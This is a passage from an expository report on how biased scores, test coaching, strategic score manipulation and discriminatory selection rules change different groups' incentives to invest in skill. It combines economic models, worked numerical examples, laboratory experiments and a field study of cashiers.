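### When tougher competition spurs people on

The biased score makes some people work harder and others give up. Without it, two members of the disadvantaged group who value a place at 0.96 and 0.92 would each make an effort of 0.90. With it, the first makes an effort of 0.95 and the second gives up.

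Something similar happens in the smallest contest that Celis and colleagues solve, in which two people compete for one place and ρ is 0.8. If both value the place at 0.8, the disadvantaged candidate makes an effort of 0.44 and the advantaged candidate makes an effort of 0.30. She knows that he might value the place at up to 1, while he knows that she values it at 0.8 at most.

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2016), in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, developed a theory of this effect and tested it with school pupils. In their model, students compete for a fixed number of university places that vary in quality, and the student with the highest score gets the best place. Scores are accurate. The groups differ only in that effort is usually harder for disadvantaged students, perhaps because their schools are worse, though some of them find it easier than most advantaged students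 do.

In *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2020) prove that when a person's rivals become stronger, she invests more if her own costs are among the lowest and less otherwise. They call the reduction the discouragement effect. Extra effort is rewarded if it moves someone past a rival, so the incentive to make it depends on how many rivals are close by. A stronger field has more people near the top, where a strong student must work harder to keep her rank, and fewer near the bottom, where a weaker student overtakes hardly anyone by working harder.

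A simple case shows the size of the two effects. The best place is worth 1 and the worst 0, the groups are equally large, and a unit of effort costs between 1 and 2. In the disadvantaged group, the number of people rises steadily with cost, so that a cost of 2 is three times as common as a cost of 1. The advantaged group has the reverse pattern. The table compares how much effort members of the disadvantaged group make, beyond the minimum needed to take part, when they compete only with each other for a proportionate share of the places and when they compete with everyone.

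| Cost of a unit of effort | Effort against own group only | Effort against everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1.75 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Competing against everyone raises effort among only about 5% of the disadvantaged group, those with the lowest costs, and lowers it among the rest. The group's average effort falls from 0.29 to 0.25. A score that underrated the group's members would have a similar effect, because for them it would be as if every rival in the other group were more productive.

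Cotton and colleagues conclude that most disadvantaged people invest more when they compete only within their own group. They tested over 500,000 combinations of assumptions, and the disadvantaged group's average investment rises in all the results they display. But these cases all use bell-shaped distributions of costs between 1 and 2, and their theorem does not guarantee the result for every distribution. Suppose that 80% of the disadvantaged group have costs close to 1 and 20% have costs close to 10, while the split in the advantaged group is 90% and 10%. Most disadvantaged people then have low costs and many rivals with similar costs. Competing with everyone makes roughly 70% of them invest more than they would against their own group, and the group's average investment rises from 0.338 to 0.354.

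The conclusion is also weaker if moving from a good university to a slightly better one matters less than the same step lower down. Under that assumption, Cotton and colleagues could guarantee in only 40% of the cases they tried that separate competition would lead at least half of the disadvantaged group to invest more. The figure rose to 87% when they left out cases in which competition mattered little or the groups were nearly alike. They find that the advantaged group's average investment can rise or fall.

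## Telling effort that builds skill from effort that raises only the score

In the contests above, extra effort always counts as merit. Preparation for a real admission test may teach the subject or only test-taking techniques, such as pacing and when to guess. The feedback loop depends on which kind of effort a group gives up. If its members stop building skill, the algorithm's low estimate of their ability becomes accurate and retraining confirms it. If they only go without test coaching, they are as able as before but their scores understate their skill, so data on their performance after admission will tend to contradict the estimate.

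### Sixty points of coaching

Suppose two groups of equal size apply to a college that admits the top 20% of scorers. Without coaching, scores in both groups would measure skill exactly and follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. Coaching adds 60 points to a person's score without improving their skill. Regardless of ability, 80% of people in one group get coaching and 20% in the other do. The groups' mean scores are then 1,048 and 1,012, a 36-point gap even though their average skill is the same.

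The table shows the chance of admission under a group-blind rule and under a group-specific rule retrained on students' later performance.

| Rule | Group | Threshold | Uncoached people | Coached people | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | More coached | 1,200 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Group-blind | Less coached | 1,200 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 17.5% |
| Group-specific | More coached | 1,218 | 13.8% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
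| Group-specific | Less coached | 1,182 | 18.1% | 27.1% | 19.9% |

Under the group-blind rule, the less-coached group's acceptance rate is 78% of the other's, so the rule fails the four-fifths test even though the groups are equally skilled. Retraining cannot help, because an algorithm that uses only one score will rank applicants in the same order no matter how often the college refits it.

If the college can use group membership, it will find the problem in its own records. Among students who scored 1,200, those from the less-coached group have about 36 points more skill on average, because fewer of them had coaching. Retraining the rule sets the two groups' thresholds 36 points apart, which makes their acceptance rates equal. If coaching had taught 60 points of real skill, students with the same score would have performed equally well, so the college would have kept one threshold and the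 acceptance rates would have stayed unequal.

The correction works only on average. An uncoached applicant from the more-coached group now has a 13.8% chance, the lowest in the table, because the college assumes she was probably coached. Garg, Li and Monachou (2021) point out more generally, in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, that a college can cancel a score's average bias against a group but usually can't cancel differences between groups in how noisy the score is.

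Under either rule, the next cohort still has almost as much reason to get coaching. Coaching raises a person's chance of getting in by 8.3 percentage points under the group-blind rule, and by 7.7 or 9.0 points under the group-specific one. If everyone got coaching, the threshold would rise to about 1,228 and the same people would get in as if nobody had. But anyone who then refused coaching would have only a 13% chance, so people would keep paying for it.

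The rules differ more in how they reward real learning. Under the group-blind rule, a course that adds 60 points of actual skill raises the average applicant's chance of selection by 9.9 percentage points in the more-coached group and 8.7 in the other. Most people score well below the threshold, but coached people are closer to it, so the same learning would lift more of them over it. Unequal coaching can therefore weaken the less-coached group's incentive to study. Under the group-specific rule, the course raises the chance by 9.3 percentage points in both groups.

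Coaching and real study also affect the rest of a person's group differently. In Coate and Loury's model, a person who builds skill improves the employer's opinion of her group, which helps its other members. Under a retrained group-specific rule, a person who gets coaching makes her group's scores less credible, so the college raises the threshold for the whole group.

Most preparation probably builds some skill and also raises the score without building skill. If 20 of the 60 points were real skill, 12 points of the 36-point gap between the groups would be real skill. To measure how much is real, a college could compare coached and uncoached students who had the same score. If both groups do equally well in their courses, coaching taught the subject. If the coached students do worse, at least some of the coaching taught only the test, though tutoring that continues at college could hide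 the difference.

### When raising a score costs one group more

The example treats who gets coaching as fixed. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) let people decide how much to raise their scores, and assume that each extra point costs at least as much in the disadvantaged group as in the advantaged one. Effort in their model changes only the score. The institution knows the costs and announces a threshold that accounts for the points people will add, but it must use the same threshold for both groups.

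An institution that faced only one group could classify everyone correctly by setting the threshold at the highest score that a barely qualified person would find worth reaching. That score is higher for the advantaged group, whose members can raise their scores more easily, so a single threshold usually fits one group at most. Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible threshold lies between the two groups' ideal ones. Every mistake then favours the advantaged group, because the institution admits some of that group's unqualified members and rejects some of the disadvantaged group's qualified members.

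The paper uses an example to examine whether subsidizing the disadvantaged group's preparation helps. Original scores, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, are spread evenly in both groups. People in the advantaged group are qualified if their original score is at least 40, and those in the disadvantaged group if theirs is at least 30, since the same score can reflect more ability in someone who has had fewer advantages. Without a subsidy, the institution sets the threshold at 39.8. This classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly but lets in unqualified advantaged applicants with original scores between 27.2 and 40.

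Now the institution offers to pay 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs. The subsidy lets that group afford more points, so the institution can raise the threshold to 54.6, which shuts out the unqualified advantaged applicants. But qualified disadvantaged applicants with original scores between 30 and 34.8 can no longer reach it. Others in their group still get in but pay more, even after the subsidy. For someone who starts at 36, the cost of reaching the threshold rises from 37% to 93% of the value of a place. The institution gains, but no applicant in either group is better off.

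The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. The harm comes from the higher threshold, and Hu and colleagues note that an institution could avoid it by keeping the threshold it used before the subsidy. The result also concerns subsidies for raising scores, not subsidies that help people become qualified.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden of a rule as the average effort qualified people would have to make to be accepted. An institution that expects gaming can make its decisions more accurate by raising its threshold, up to a point, but a higher threshold always increases the burden.

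A stricter threshold can also widen the gap in burden between groups. Suppose qualified people in two groups are on average 30 points short of the threshold, and a point costs $10 in one group and $20 in the other. The average burdens are $300 and $600. If a stricter threshold increases the average shortfall to 50 points, the burdens become $500 and $1,000, and the gap grows from $300 to $500. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap also grows if points cost everyone the same but qualified members of one group start with weaker records. They found this pattern in the credit scores Liu and colleagues used for their simulation, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who did.

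These figures include money that people may never spend, since anyone who would have to pay more than a place is worth will give up instead. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that, when measured by people's actual losses, the disadvantaged group still does no better than the other, but the gap does not necessarily grow as the threshold rises. In either case, the expense makes skill less valuable. A qualified applicant who must spend $1,000 on coaching to win a $20,000 place gains only $19,000.

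### Choosing between gaming and learning

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model people who can choose between gaming, which raises only the score, and improvement, which also makes them qualified. Improvement takes more effort but usually raises the score further. If the effort isn't too great, people just below the threshold tend to game, because a small boost will probably be enough, while people further down improve. The researchers conclude that a firm that expects gaming will set a higher threshold, and that more people will then improve because gaming no longer raises their scores enough to be selected.

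Whether a higher threshold leads more people to build skill depends on where they start. In the college example, suppose each person can get coaching that adds 60 points to their score or take a more expensive course that adds 150 points of real skill, and that a place is worth more than either costs. With the threshold at 1,200, people who would otherwise score between 1,140 and 1,200 get coaching, and those between 1,050 and 1,140 take the course. If the threshold rises to 1,260, the people who got coaching switch to the course, but those between 1,050 and 1,110 give up. The share taking the course falls from 16% to 13% in a group with a mean of 1,000 and rises from 17% to 18% in a group with a mean of 1,150. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's proof avoids this problem by assuming that unqualified people's scores fall within a narrower range than the one in which improvement is the best choice.

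They also find that fairness constraints can backfire. A firm that must equalise acceptance rates or true positive rates typically lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold, and more of that group's unqualified members then get in by gaming rather than improving. In a simulation based on credit scores, this left fewer Black applicants qualified when the firm ignored how people would respond. A firm that foresaw the responses lowered the threshold less, and more people in both groups became qualified.

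The sizes of these effects are doubtful. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite estimates that real improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, but in their simulation, unqualified people who improve gain 45% to 85% of the entire scale. US credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, so the simulated gains look several times too large. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, suggest directly limiting the difference between groups' incentives for useful effort. In their experiments, this limit reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed in the features that the designer wanted people to improve.

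An evaluator can also misjudge how productive effort is. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025), a school and the wider market wrongly believe that a group has less innate ability, and no evidence changes their minds. When the group does better than they expected, they conclude that its members get unusually good results from studying. The school wants to encourage this supposedly productive effort, so it assesses the group more closely. Results then provide more information about each person and count for more, so members of the underrated group work harder than equally able people outside it.

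This prediction is the opposite of Coate and Loury's, in which a low opinion of a group can reduce its investment. But if the market pays only for ability, the underrated group works harder and earns less. The prediction of greater effort also requires the school to choose how closely to assess each group. If everyone sits the same test under the same conditions, equally able groups in this model work equally hard. Echenique and Li argue that repeated test retakes, which favour richer students, increase the relative cost of effort for poorer ones and make the distorted beliefs worse.

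### Who prepares for admission tests, and what it adds

Test preparation of some kind is common in the United States. ACT (2021), which runs one of the two main admission tests, reports that 64% of those who took its test in 2018 had done at least one preparation activity, counting the use of a study guide. Paid help is much less evenly spread. Garg and colleagues cite research by Espenshade and Radford in which 78% of high-income students and only 8% of lower-income students used a test preparation service, a wider gap than the 80% and 20% in the example.

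The 60 points in the example match a real figure. *SAT prep tools offer great advantages* (2006) reports that students who took private classes for the SAT, the other main test, scored 60 points higher on average than those who did not. But the students who took classes came disproportionately from richer families and might have scored higher anyway. Buchmann, Condron and Roscigno, in *Shadow Education, American Style*, found that social-class differences in preparation have at least moderate effects on SAT scores and enrolment at selective colleges. A study of students who were in their second year of high school in 2002, reported by Inside Higher Ed, found that one-to-one tutoring had hardly any effect on scores in any racial or ethnic group.

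Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025) concludes from a review of the evidence that richer students use preparation programmes more, that the programmes have a modest effect on scores, and that wider access would not close the large gaps by race and class. Its figures on who prepares are for the high school class of 2013, so they predate AI tutors and the spread of test-optional admissions. None of this research separates score gains that reflect new skill from those that do not.

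Coaching of this size could explain only a small part of the gap between rich and poor. According to Harvard Gazette's *New study finds wide gap in SAT/ACT test scores* (2023), children of the richest 1% of Americans were 13 times as likely as children of low-income families to score 1,300 or more. In the college example, if coaching raised everyone's score by 60 points in one group and nobody's in the other, people in the first group would be only 1.7 times as likely to reach 1,300. Most of the gap must have other sources, such as differences in schooling that begin early in life. An auditor who attributed the whole gap to coaching would overcorrect and overlook a real difference in skill, which may itself reflect a low return to studying.

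### Dropping the test

If a test mostly measures who could afford coaching, a college might do better without it. Milli and colleagues give the example of a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and makes admissions only slightly more accurate. The University of California stopped considering SAT and ACT scores in 2021.

Garg and colleagues study what a college loses and gains by dropping a test requirement. It loses information, perhaps most about disadvantaged applicants, because admissions officers are less familiar with their schools and the people who write their letters. It gains applicants who could not take the test. They cite Hyman's finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would score that well but take neither the SAT nor the ACT. When the University of California, Berkeley, dropped a test requirement for graduate study,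 applications to academic master's programmes from under-represented minorities rose by 82% in a year, although other things may also have changed that year.

In Garg and colleagues' model, dropping the test always lowers the average skill of those admitted if everyone can take it, but may make the class more or less diverse. If some people can't take it, the result depends on how many can't and how much the rest of the application reveals. Using data from the University of Texas at Austin, the researchers found realistic cases in which dropping the test improved both skill and diversity, and others in which it worsened both. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy in Algorithm Design* summarises a compatible finding by Liang, Lu and Mu that giving up accuracy in every group for the sake of fairness makes sense only if the available data inevitably produce more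 errors for one group than for another.

The model leaves out effort, so it does not show how the incentive to study changes. A rough calculation can combine it with Lundberg and Startz's point that noisy measurement lowers the reward for skill. Suppose two equally skilled groups apply to a college that admits 20% of applicants. The test is equally accurate for both groups, with an error variance equal to the variance of skill. For the familiar group, the rest of the application is as accurate as the test, but for the unfamiliar group its error variance is four times as large. The college weights the test and the rest of the application by their accuracy for each group. The table shows each group's acceptance rate and how much the average member's chance of admission rises if she improves her skill by a tenth of a standard deviation.

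| Policy | Group | Acceptance rate | Gain from improving skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test required | Familiar | 21% | 2.4 points |
| Test required | Unfamiliar | 19% | 2.1 points |
| Test dropped | Familiar | 25% | 2.3 points |
| Test dropped | Unfamiliar | 15% | 1.1 points |

Dropping the test hardly changes the familiar group's incentive to study, but halves it for members of the unfamiliar group who could have taken the test. For members who could not, the gain from studying rises from nothing to 1.1 points. The unfamiliar group's average incentive improves only if at least about half of its members were shut out. Hyman's figures suggest the share is about a third, at least among students able to score well. If so, removing the barrier to the test would do more for incentives than dropping the test.

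Dropping the test also ends spending on coaching for it, which is a saving if the coaching teaches nothing useful beyond the test. But applicants can pay for help with other parts of an application. Garg and colleagues cite evidence that essay content is more closely related to household income than SAT scores are, so a college that relies more on essays may just shift the coaching from the test to the essays.

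## Testing the prediction in experiments

The calculations so far assume that people invest less when the return on investing is lower. Researchers can test this in an experiment by assigning people to groups at random and setting the costs and rewards themselves. A fair test has to give the groups different returns, because a lower acceptance rate alone may not change the return. The difference must also be large enough for participants to care about, and they must understand the selection rule well enough to notice the difference.

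### Equal returns and unequal acceptance

Yang's online experiment of August 2025 seems to contradict the theory. Its 553 participants could each invest up to 20 units of money in becoming qualified. Hiring then depended on a test with three possible scores and on the assumption that 50% of one group and 20% of the other were qualified. Members of the second group were therefore hired less often, yet that group invested 17.7% more. Yang had pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The difference in investment was not statistically significant in the first round alone, the only round in which earlier results could not have influenced people's choices.

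However, both groups had the same financial reason to invest. In each group, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was 0.7, and every unit invested returned 1.05 units on average. Someone who invested all 20 units could expect to get back 21, a gain of one US cent.

A variant of the earlier test with pass, unclear and fail results shows how this can happen. Suppose a qualified person has a 70% chance of "pass" and a 30% chance of "unclear", while an unqualified person has a 30% chance of "unclear" and a 70% chance of "fail". The employer thinks well enough of the first group to accept its members with unclear results, but rejects members of the second group with the same results. Becoming qualified then raises a person's chance of getting the job from 30% to 100% in the first group and from zero to 70% in the second, a gain of 70 percentage points in both.

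Yang's main result therefore shows how people react to a lower acceptance rate when investing pays the same in both groups. It counts against the idea that frequent rejection is discouraging in itself, but it cannot show whether people invest less when investing pays less. With only a cent at stake, small influences could also have swayed people's choices. Some may have invested because they liked the challenge or thought a group with poor odds had to try harder.

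Yang also ran a "No Risk" treatment, in which the disadvantaged group invested 24% more than in the main treatment. But this treatment changed the returns as well as the risk. Investing everything gained the disadvantaged group about 9.8 units and the other group about 3.8, compared with one unit for each in the main treatment. The theory would predict the increase in investment if people respond to returns, so the comparison cannot separate that response from a dislike of risk.

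A better design would vary acceptance and returns separately. In the hypothetical version below, participants can keep 20 units or spend them all on becoming qualified, and being hired is worth 60 units.

| Rule | Chance without investing | Chance after investing | Acceptance rate if half invest | Average gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, high return | 0% | 70% | 35% | 22 units |
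| Lenient, high return | 30% | 100% | 65% | 22 units |
| Strict, low return | 10% | 30% | 20% | −8 units |
| Lenient, low return | 70% | 90% | 80% | −8 units |

If people respond to returns, more will invest under the first two rules than under the last two. If they respond to rejection, investment rates will differ between the strict and lenient rules. At 10 cents a unit, a participant would gain $2.20 on average by investing under the first two rules and lose 80 cents under the last two. Asking participants beforehand to state their chances with and without investing would show whether they understood the rule.

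### Letting employers and workers respond to each other

Yang's hiring rule started from fixed beliefs. In other experiments, participants play the employers, so a group's investment can change how employers treat it. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) turns Coate and Loury's model into a classroom game of this kind, with half the workers "purple" and half "green". Each worker's cost of investing is random, and employers see the worker's colour and test result but not whether the worker invested (Veconlab, *Statistical Discrimination*, game instructions).

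*Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005) describes sessions in which purple workers started at a disadvantage. For ten rounds, green workers' costs ranged from zero to 50 cents and purple workers' from 50 cents to $1. For the next 50 rounds, both groups' costs ranged from zero to $1. The experimenters did not announce the change, and had told everyone only that costs would be random amounts between zero and $1.

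In every session, green workers invested more and got more of the jobs during the first ten rounds. When costs became equal, purple workers' investment rose sharply and green workers' fell. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the new costs looked cheap to purple workers, who had been paying 75 cents on average, and expensive to green workers, who had been paying 25. In one session, purple workers overtook green workers and stayed ahead in both investment and hiring. The same reversal happened in a classroom session.

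In another session, the original disadvantage lasted. Purple workers began investing more at once, but employers took about ten rounds to start hiring more of them, because they never learned whether the workers they rejected had invested. Four of the six employers treated the colours differently. Two hired green workers even with bad test results but tended not to hire purple workers, and two favoured green workers when the results were mixed. Green workers continued to invest more than purple workers. The self-confirming loop can therefore arise among real people, but an initial disadvantage does not reliably produce it.

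De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, ran a similar game without giving either colour a worse start. Being hired was worth 150 to a worker, and the cost of investing was spread evenly between zero and 100. Workers who had invested passed the test 75% of the time, and the others 25%. If employers hire everyone who passes, investing raises a worker's expected earnings by 75 before costs, so the three-quarters of workers whose costs are below 75 should invest. If employers hire nobody of a given colour, no worker of that colour should invest. Either outcome could last for either colour, but the researchers found no systematic discrimination when workers applied one at a time.

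They did find it when workers of different colours competed for the same job. An employer who considers one applicant at a time may accept workers of both colours, even if one colour has a slightly worse record. But if the employer must choose between two applicants with the same test result, there is reason to pick the one whose group has the better record, however small the difference. This extends the earlier analysis of fixed places, in which rivals affect each other through the threshold.

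In de Haan and colleagues' basic model, workers who face discrimination should stop investing altogether, but in the experiment they continued to invest at a fairly high rate. A substantial minority of employers refused to favour either colour even when favouring one would have earned them more, and most of the others used colour only to choose between applicants with equal results.

A rough calculation with the same payoffs suggests that discrimination that only breaks ties lowers the return to investing much less than outright exclusion does. Suppose a purple worker competes with a green one, three-quarters of green workers invest, and employers hire only people who pass. Investing is worth 52 to the purple worker if the employer chooses at random when both pass, 28 if the employer always picks the green worker when both pass, and nothing if the employer never hires purple workers. If one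 vendor supplied every employer with an algorithm that broke ties in favour of green workers, there would be no colour-blind employers left to keep the return up.

### A disadvantage that persisted

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, produced a more durable gap. They ran 15 sessions with 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine. In each round, the computer paired a worker with a firm. The worker decided whether to train and the firm decided whether to hire, each without knowing the other's choice. The firm saw the worker's colour but no test result. Everyone could also see how often workers of each colour had trained and been hired in all earlier rounds.

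At the normal training cost, a worker gained 200 tokens by training if the firm hired her and lost 400 if it did not. Training therefore paid on average if her chance of getting the job was at least two-thirds. Hiring paid on average for the firm if the chance that the worker had trained was also at least two-thirds. A token was worth one cent, and only one round, picked at random, counted towards earnings.

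For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers 400 tokens more than green workers, so purple workers could never profit from it. The costs were then equal for ten rounds. Next, firms received a bonus for each purple worker they hired, and in the last stage there was no bonus. The table covers the version in which the bonus was 200 tokens and lasted ten rounds. The average gain from training is calculated from the game's payoffs and the share of workers whom firms hired.

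| Stage | Workers | Share hired | Average gain from training | Share who trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | Green | 91% | 146 | 90% |
| Unequal costs | Purple | 14% | −716 | 7% |
| Equal costs | Green | 89% | 134 | 86% |
| Equal costs | Purple | 52% | −88 | 50% |
| Bonus for hiring purple workers | Green | 73% | 38 | 76% |
| Bonus for hiring purple workers | Purple | 70% | 20 | 65% |
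| Bonus removed | Green | 72% | 32 | 80% |
| Bonus removed | Purple | 42% | −148 | 48% |

Training rates follow the gain closely. Green workers trained less as the gain shrank, although nobody had changed their costs or abilities. Purple workers trained more when the bonus led firms to hire them, and less when the bonus ended. Because workers and firms were reacting to each other, the table does not isolate the effect of hiring on training. However, the experimenters did control the changes in costs and bonuses that started these shifts.

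The response was weaker than the theory predicts, since half of purple workers trained even when they could expect to lose 88 tokens by doing so. Across all versions of the experiment, 12% of purple workers never trained in the equal-cost stage, while 27% of purple workers and 75% of green workers trained in every round. One reason is that participants were more optimistic about purple workers than the public record on their screens justified. Their choices were optimal 85% of the time given their own stated beliefs, compared with 73% of the time given the public record.

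Beliefs also help explain why the gap returned. Firms' opinions of purple workers hardly improved while the bonus was in place. From those opinions, Dianat and colleagues calculate that firms would have hired purple workers in only 42% of meetings without the bonus. A larger bonus of 900 tokens, enough to make hiring a purple worker profitable whatever she had done, did not prevent the gap from returning either.

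Dianat and colleagues found somewhat longer-lasting benefits when the 200-token bonus ran for 20 rounds. The hiring gap fell from 20 points before the bonus to 8 points after it ended, but only because firms hired fewer green workers. Firms hired 63% of purple workers both before and after the bonus, and the share of purple workers who trained fell from 75% to 67%.

The main difference between this game and a selection algorithm is that the firm sees nothing about the individual. A trained worker is no more likely to be hired than an untrained worker of the same colour, so the true and false positive rates are equal within each colour. Workers gain from training only because it raises their earnings once hired. A higher acceptance rate therefore directly increases the return to training, which it did not do in Yang's experiment. This could explain why the group with the lower hiring rate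 invested less in this game but more in Yang's study.

It may also explain why the disadvantage lasted longer than in Fryer and colleagues' sessions. There, a purple worker could use a test result to show an employer that she was better than her group's record, whereas firms in Dianat and colleagues' game could judge workers only by the group's record.

### What happens when the employer is a computer

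Kidd, Carlin and Pot's 2008 experiment is closer to selection by an algorithm, because participants played only the workers and a computer made the hiring decisions. Dianat and colleagues report that it followed Coate and Loury's model, with a test that gave some information about who had invested, and that workers invested more than the theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar result from Schotter and Weigelt's 1992 experiment, in which pairs of students competed for a prize and put in slightly more effort than predicted.

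People may invest more than a formula predicts even when nobody is disadvantaged, so this alone does not show that they are responding to disadvantage. It is more useful to compare two groups, or the same people under two rules. Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd made the second kind of comparison in 2013, with a design similar to Kidd and colleagues'. Workers invested significantly more after the experimenters removed an affirmative-action quota than while it was in force. Dianat and colleagues attribute this to the weak incentives of workers who know they will get the job, which supports the earlier calculation that a lenient rule can discourage investment. In Dianat and colleagues' own game, by contrast, certainty of getting the job makes training most worthwhile.

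### Employers who ignore the evidence

In *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination*, Campos-Mercade and Mengel (2022) tested a case that neither Yang's experiment nor these games cover, in which people of equal ability face different returns because an employer misreads their achievements. Workers with high ability always succeeded if they pursued education, those with medium ability sometimes did, and those with low ability never did. "Red" workers had lower average ability than "green" ones. Employers saw each worker's group and education but not their ability.

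An educated member of the weaker group can be the better choice. Suppose 20 of 100 green workers have high ability and 60 have medium ability, while 20 of 100 red workers have high ability and 20 have medium ability. If everyone pursues education, and all of the high-ability workers, half of the medium-ability workers and none of the others succeed, then 20 of the 50 educated green workers have high ability, compared with 20 of the 30 educated red workers. An employer who uses all this evidence should prefer the educated red worker, but one who considers only the group averages will choose the green worker, and the red worker will have gained nothing from her education.

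The employers' decisions fitted this second pattern, which psychologists call conservatism, more often than they fitted correct reasoning. Employers hired red workers 52% less often than they would have if all employers had reasoned correctly. Red workers pursued education much less often than green workers of the same ability. Campos-Mercade and Mengel also varied the share of conservative employers, and conclude that employers' neglect of the evidence caused red workers to seek less education. The employers' decisions did not improve with experience, and the researchers point out that employers had less chance to learn because many able red workers had dropped out.

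This is the strongest experimental evidence here that disadvantage can reduce investment, because it compares workers of equal ability and varies how much employers reward their education. However, it concerns human error, and a model fitted to plenty of good data is less likely to ignore strong evidence. A model may still give an achievement little weight if few people in the training data had it or if the data record it badly, which would have a similar effect on the return on investment.

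In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier decision, whether to apply at all. They assigned participants in a large online experiment to be recruiters or candidates for a coding task. Some candidates' CVs showed their gender and age along with a rough indication of skill, while others' hid gender and age. Hiding them led more candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job to apply. This suggests that people respond to the treatment they expect, but applying is a different choice from acquiring a skill, and the two need to be measured separately.

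### Working twice as hard or giving up

Members of disadvantaged groups often hear that they must work twice as hard as everyone else. Yang's result seems to show people doing something like that, while Campos-Mercade and Mengel's shows people giving up. Both responses can make sense. Campos-Mercade and Mengel explain that people whom employers underrate may gain more than others from an achievement that sets them apart, or may gain less because nothing they do changes the employer's mind.

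As with the biased score in the earlier contest, people work harder if the higher standard is still worth meeting and give up if it is not. Suppose an employer hires anyone from a favoured group who has one certificate, but requires two from each person in the disadvantaged group. The job is worth 1 to everyone. People in the favoured group will earn one certificate if it costs them less than 1. People in the disadvantaged group will earn two if each costs them less than 0.5, and otherwise none. The table gives the results for three ranges of costs, assuming costs are spread evenly over each range.

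| Cost of each certificate | Certificates per person, favoured group | Share of disadvantaged group who earn two | Certificates per person, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 1 | 17% | 0.33 |

In the middle row, half of the disadvantaged group earn twice as many certificates as anyone in the favoured group, and the other half earn none. The two groups have the same average, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the stricter rule had no effect. Researchers therefore need to report how many people invest nothing as well as how much the group invests in total. A study of successful applicants alone would include only those members of the disadvantaged group who worked harder.

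People are most likely to make an extra effort when they can meet the higher standard with a manageable amount of effort and are confident that the employer will count what they achieve. This includes people who didn't need to invest before because the rule was so lenient. It also includes the most productive people in a contest, who Cotton and colleagues' theory predicts will work harder against stronger rivals. People are more likely to cut their investment when the algorithm gives their achievements little weight, or when the standard is so high that even a large effort will probably fail.

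The size of the investment matters too. Participants in an online experiment may give up a few cents for a decision that takes seconds, whereas a professional qualification can take years and cost a person wages they cannot replace. If extra effort is common when the investment is small and withdrawal is common when it is large, extra effort will tend to be more common in short experiments than in a labour market.

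## Looking for lost investment in schools and workplaces

Laboratory games can show that people respond to returns, but not how much a real selection rule reduces a group's investment. Comparing the preparation of different groups, such as the courses people take or the grades they get, isn't enough to measure this effect, because several causes can produce the same difference. The first row of the table describes a group in which 60% of people invest. The other rows give possible reasons why only 40% of a second group do.

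| Situation | Actual return | Return people expect | Range of costs | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 60% |
| Second group, lower return | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 40% |
| Second group, higher costs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 to 1.5 | 40% |
| Second group, poor information | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 40% |

The algorithm gives the second group a lower return on investment only in the second row. Investing may instead be harder for the group because of worse schools or less free time, or its members may have poor information and underestimate what they would gain. A survey of who took which courses would give the same figures whichever explanation was true.

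To isolate the effect of the return, a researcher needs an event that changes the return for one group but affects both groups equally in every other way. Suppose a new rule lowers the return for Greens but not for Blues, and the share of Greens who invest falls from 60% to 45%. Course fees rise in the same year, and the share of Blues who invest falls from 70% to 65%. Subtracting the Blues' 5-point fall from the Greens' 15-point fall gives the best estimate of the rule's effect, a fall of 10 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the higher fees would have affected both groups equally and the Blues' return stayed the same.

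### Cashiers under different managers

Equal results can be as misleading as unequal ones. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) found that minority and majority cashiers at a French grocery chain served about the same number of customers a day, but that the minority cashiers did worse on days when they worked under biased managers.

The study followed 204 new cashiers in 34 stores over 4,371 working days. The researchers classified cashiers with names of North African or Sub-Saharan African origin, about 28% of the total, as minority workers. A computer program set the new cashiers' shifts without asking for their preferences, so their assignment to managers on a given day was close to random. The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which records how quickly people link North African names with words such as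 "incompetent". They compared each cashier's work under more and less biased managers, and checked whether it changed more for minority cashiers than for majority cashiers.

When a manager was one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by about 1 percentage point relative to majority cashiers', a large increase given the average rate of 1.6%. Minority cashiers also scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, compared with an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. On days with unbiased managers, they served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Most managers showed some bias, so such days were rare, and the 9% figure comes from only about 300 working days. The test also measures bias unreliably, which probably makes the other estimates too small.

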